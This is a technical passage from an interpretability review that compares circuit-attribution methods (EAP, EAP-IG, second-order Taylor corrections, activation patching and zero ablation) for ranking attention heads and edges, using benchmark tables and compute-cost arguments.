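EAP-IG's advantage over EAP came mainly from ranking the top 50 or so edges more accurately. Most edges hardly matter, so whether a small circuit works depends on the order of the top ones. EAP-IG did not estimate the effects of patching more accurately overall. Its scores had a higher Pearson correlation with the measured effects, above 0.8 on every task, but its errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, and EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately.

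The number of heads pruned determines which part of the ranking matters. To keep only 14 of BERT's 144 heads, one must rank the most important heads accurately. Removing only 14 requires an accurate ranking of the least important heads, where Hanna and colleagues' result gives no reason to prefer integration.

### How the metric changes the verdict

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger et al., 2025) compares circuit-finding methods on four models and several tasks. It measures the faithfulness of circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of a model's edges and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit may outperform the full model by leaving out components that harm performance. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better.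 CMD penalises circuits for performing either worse or better than the full model.

The benchmark includes two versions of EAP-IG. The input version mixes embeddings, so $Z$ points need about $Z$ passes. The per-layer version mixes the activations of one layer at a time, so it needs about $Z$ passes for each of the $L$ layers. AttAttr also needs about $Z$ passes per layer, but it uses 20 points instead of the benchmark's five. The table gives some of the results, where IOI is the task about Mary and John.

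| Model and task | CPR: one gradient / input / per-layer | CMD: one gradient / input / per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 1.20 / 1.85 / 1.82 | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | 0.26 / 1.63 / 1.63 | 0.15 / 0.02 / 0.01 |
| Gemma-2 2B, IOI | 1.29 / 3.20 / 2.07 | 0.06 / 0.04 / 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, arithmetic | 0.55 / 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.01 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, questions about colours | 1.00 / 1.05 / 0.79 | 0.09 / 0.14 / 0.13 |
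| Llama-3.1 8B, harder science questions | 0.82 / 0.98 / 0.63 | 0.18 / 0.22 / 0.37 |

The input version beat the single gradient on CPR in all 11 combinations of model and task. On CMD, it was better in four, tied in four and worse in three. The per-layer version was better than the single gradient in seven combinations and worse in four on CPR, and did especially badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1. More computation therefore did not reliably give better circuits. The results may differ between metrics because circuits for CPR use the edges with the highest scores, while those for CMD use the edges with the largest absolute scores. If a single gradient gives an edge the wrong sign, it harms the CPR circuit more directly.

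Small differences in CMD may not mean much. In the benchmark paper, the input version lowered Gemma-2's CMD from 0.06 to 0.04 on IOI and from 0.08 to 0.06 on the colour questions. When Zhang and Wang ran the same comparisons, the input version raised CMD from 0.045 to 0.054 and from 0.071 to 0.078.

Exact patching was not always the best method either. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, it chose circuits with a worse CMD (0.49) than a single gradient did (0.15). Mueller and colleagues also tested a small model that they had trained to use a known circuit, and scored how well each method ranked the circuit's edges, with 0.5 being no better than chance. Exact patching scored 0.28, the single gradient 0.73, the input version 0.71 and the per-layer version 0.81. Exact patching is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of its poor results. It also measures each edge with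 all the others intact, whereas building a circuit replaces most of them at once.

### Errors in the effects of single heads

Zhang and Wang instead test how accurately each method predicts the effect of patching one head, measured as the change in the log-probability of the correct next token. Their main metric is the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects on each task, divided by the range of true effects.

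They use per-head integration, which moves one head's activation from its value on the first text to its value on the second while the other heads stay fixed. EAP-IG and similar methods move all components together, so their scores also include interactions between components. AttAttr's joint path differs from a single-head path in the same way.

| Model and task | One gradient | Integration, 10 points | Second-order, 1 step | Second-order, 5 steps |
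|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 3.3% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2, range of years | 44.1% | 33.0% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 17.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M, range of years | 35.7% | 24.6% | 25.6% | 21.5% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 63.9% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 3.2% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6% | 32.0% | 35.8% | 32.1% |
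| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5% | 6.6% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 40.6% | 43.2% | 40.7% |

Integration was significantly more accurate than the single gradient in all nine cases. It removed most of the error on three of the four IOI tasks, but less than a quarter of it on the factual tasks.

The large remaining errors are strange because, with enough points, the integral for one head must equal the effect of patching it. Yet on Pythia's IOI task, the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. On the factual tasks, the average errors of the five-step correction and integration are within half a percentage point of each other, though both methods are far from the measured effects. If both have nearly converged, something other than the number of steps must cause the error. The path and the patching experiment may not have changed exactly the same thing, for example if they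 covered different token positions, but the paper doesn't explain the error.

More accurate effect estimates also did little to improve the ranking of heads. On the range-of-years task in GPT-2, the single gradient recovered 70.1% of the true top five heads, and integration recovered 73.0%. For the top 20, they recovered 49.1% and 49.4%. In Pythia-410M, integration raised recovery from 76.0% to 80.0% for the top five and from 49.8% to 51.0% for the top 20. Pruning uses only the order of the scores, so a method can greatly reduce their error and still leave the choice of heads almost unchanged.

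The accuracy of a single gradient also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching, which estimates effects from a single gradient, with activation patching, which measures them, in two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the estimated and measured effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for changes to directions in the instruction, but the measured effect was negative.

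### Why 25 GPU-days is the wrong price

Zhang and Wang estimate that per-head integration would take about 25 GPU-days per task for models with at least 8 billion parameters, and they leave it out of their tests of those models. Using 10 integration points for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads requires 10,240 forward-and-backward passes per prompt.

Activation patching measures the same effects exactly with 1,024 forward passes, so per-head integration is unnecessary at this scale if only the total for each head matters. All-at-once integration needs 10 passes per prompt for the whole model. AttAttr falls between the two, with 640 passes (20 points for each of 32 layers), so the 25 GPU-days figure does not apply to it.

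All-at-once integration is quick on GPT-2. Zhang and Wang scored all 32,491 edges on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds with one gradient and 4.9 seconds with EAP-IG. Their own correction took 5.8 seconds with one step and 4.5 seconds with five.

### The second-order correction

The correction adds information about how fast the gradient changes. For a head with activation $a$ and a change of $\delta$ to that activation, a second-order Taylor expansion of the output $M$ gives

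$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H \delta ,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A program doesn't have to compute the whole matrix. It first computes the gradient, then differentiates $\nabla M \cdot \delta$ once more, which gives the product $H\delta$ (a Hessian–vector product).

If the change is too large, the curvature at the start of the path does not describe the rest of the path well. On Pythia-410M's IOI task, the one-step correction raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%. Zhang and Wang therefore divide the path into $K$ steps and compute a new gradient and correction at the start of each. With five steps, the error fell to 18.0%.

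The five-step correction takes ten backward passes, the same as ten-point integration. The two methods were statistically tied on seven of the nine tasks, and the correction was significantly better on the IOI task in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. On Pythia's IOI task, the error was 18.0% for the five-step correction, 18.5% for 35-point integration and 17.3% for ten-point integration. The paper uses the first two figures to claim better accuracy with 3.5 times less compute, but ten-point integration had a lower error than the correction with the same compute.

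In larger models, the correction again helped much more on some tasks than on others. For Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error from 19.8% to 3.5% on IOI, but only from 53.2% to 48.7% on facts. For Gemma-2-9B on facts, the error fell from 60.8% to 56.9%.

Ordinary integration with midpoints may achieve the same accuracy with fewer backward passes. Suppose the output along the path is $e^\alpha$, which rises by 1.718 between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$. Estimating the rise from the gradient at the start gives 1. With two backward passes, the one-step correction gives 1.5 and two midpoint gradients give 1.701. With four, the two-step correction gives 1.655 and four midpoint gradients give 1.714. Zhang and Wang's bound on the error after $K$ steps is proportional to $1/(6K^2)$. The corresponding bound for $2K$ midpoints is proportional to $1/(96K^2)$, which is 16 times smaller for the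 same number of backward passes.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) supports using the midpoint. It compares estimates with the effect of replacing a model's whole internal state at one point in the network, and finds that midpoint gradients come close to this effect at the position where the model produces its answer. On mirrored sets of inputs, gradients from the start of the path give an error about twice as large as the midpoint error and opposite in sign. In numerical integration, the error of the trapezoidal rule, which averages the values at the two ends of an interval, has the same relation to the error of the midpoint rule.

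### Correcting one head or all of them together

The correction saves computation only if one calculation serves many heads. Computing it separately for each head has the same problem as per-head integration, because the second derivative for one head takes at least one more backward pass, whereas a single forward pass measures that head's effect exactly.

Zhang and Wang report obtaining the corrections for all heads from a single Hessian–vector product. But that product also includes interactions between heads. Suppose the output is $x_1x_2$, and both activations change from 0 to 1. Patching either one alone has no effect, because the other is still 0. The gradient at the start correctly predicts this, and so does a separate second-order correction for each head. A combined correction gives each head 0.5, because it splits the interaction equally between them, as integrated gradients would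 on a joint path. The low errors on tasks such as GPT-2's IOI suggest that those experiments corrected the heads separately, or that the heads interacted only weakly.

Their method for choosing which heads to correct has a related difficulty. It flags a head if the second-order term is large compared with the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M\cdot\delta|}.$$

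In one test, correcting only the flagged heads gave 97% of the full improvement for 28% of the stated compute. However, computing $\tilde R$ already requires the second-order term, so the one-step correction is available for every head before any are flagged. The score seems more useful for deciding which heads to patch exactly or to correct with several steps. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of those whose estimates were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

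Zhang and colleagues' Guided-AP instead corrects the estimates with a few exact measurements, which works on a single prompt because many of the errors have the same sign. This lowered the error by up to 26% compared with using the same computation to check the largest estimates. Over many prompts, corrections learned from exact measurements reduced the error in average effects on factual completion by 75 to 79%. Head pruning averages scores over many examples, so this could be an alternative to integration that needs less computation. However, it would improve estimates of single effects rather than divide joint ones.

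### Zero ablation or patching as the standard

The choice between zero ablation and activation patching affects how well a single gradient appears to work. Zero ablation is the right standard for a pruning score because pruning sets a head's output to zero. It may be a poor way to study how the intact model works, however. Hanna and colleagues cite advice against it because a component's output may never be close to zero in normal use, so zeroing it may break the model even if the component is unimportant.

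Zhang and Wang's zero-ablation experiment is the closest of their tests to AttAttr's baseline, and it also tests the prediction behind the Taylor score. The table gives the median error over heads and prompts for zero ablation and for substituting activations from another prompt.

| Model and task | Zero: one gradient / corrected | Other prompt: one gradient / corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 13.2% / 2.2% | 4.9% / 0.9% |
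| Pythia-410M, IOI | 9.4% / 4.7% | 13.3% / 8.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 19.2% / 4.1% | 17.0% / 3.5% |

Under zero ablation, the single gradient's prediction for a typical head was wrong by 9 to 19%. In GPT-2 this error was almost three times as large as the error with activations from another prompt, while in Pythia zero ablation gave the smaller error. Errors of this size would usually not change which heads rank near the top and bottom, but a few important heads could still have larger errors. The experiment removes one head at a time, so it cannot detect redundancy between heads, and it does not include integrated gradients.

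The result of patching depends on the second text. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that different ways of corrupting a text can lead to different circuits for the same task. Its method needs only paraphrases of the original texts and looks for directions the gradients share. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, the paper reports results comparable to or better than those of EAP and its variants on 12 tasks. AttAttr doesn't need a second text either, but its scores depend on the zero baseline.

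Even an accurate measurement of importance doesn't show that a component does anything specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used EAP-IG to find circuits of attention heads and feed-forward networks for six tasks in five models. Zeroing a task's circuit usually reduced accuracy more than zeroing a random set of components of the same size and composition. But zeroing another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as zeroing the task's own, with an average difference of only 0.7 percentage points. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components on average. Circuits found for the same task by EAP-IG and by relevance patching, another attribution method, shared only 23%.

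Feed-forward networks made up a large part of these circuits, over 90% in the two Gemma-2 models, so the result may not carry over to attention heads alone. One could test this for AttAttr by removing the heads that score highest on SST-2 from a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI. If this lowered the model's accuracy as much as removing the heads that score highest on MNLI, the scores would mainly identify heads that BERT needs for any task.
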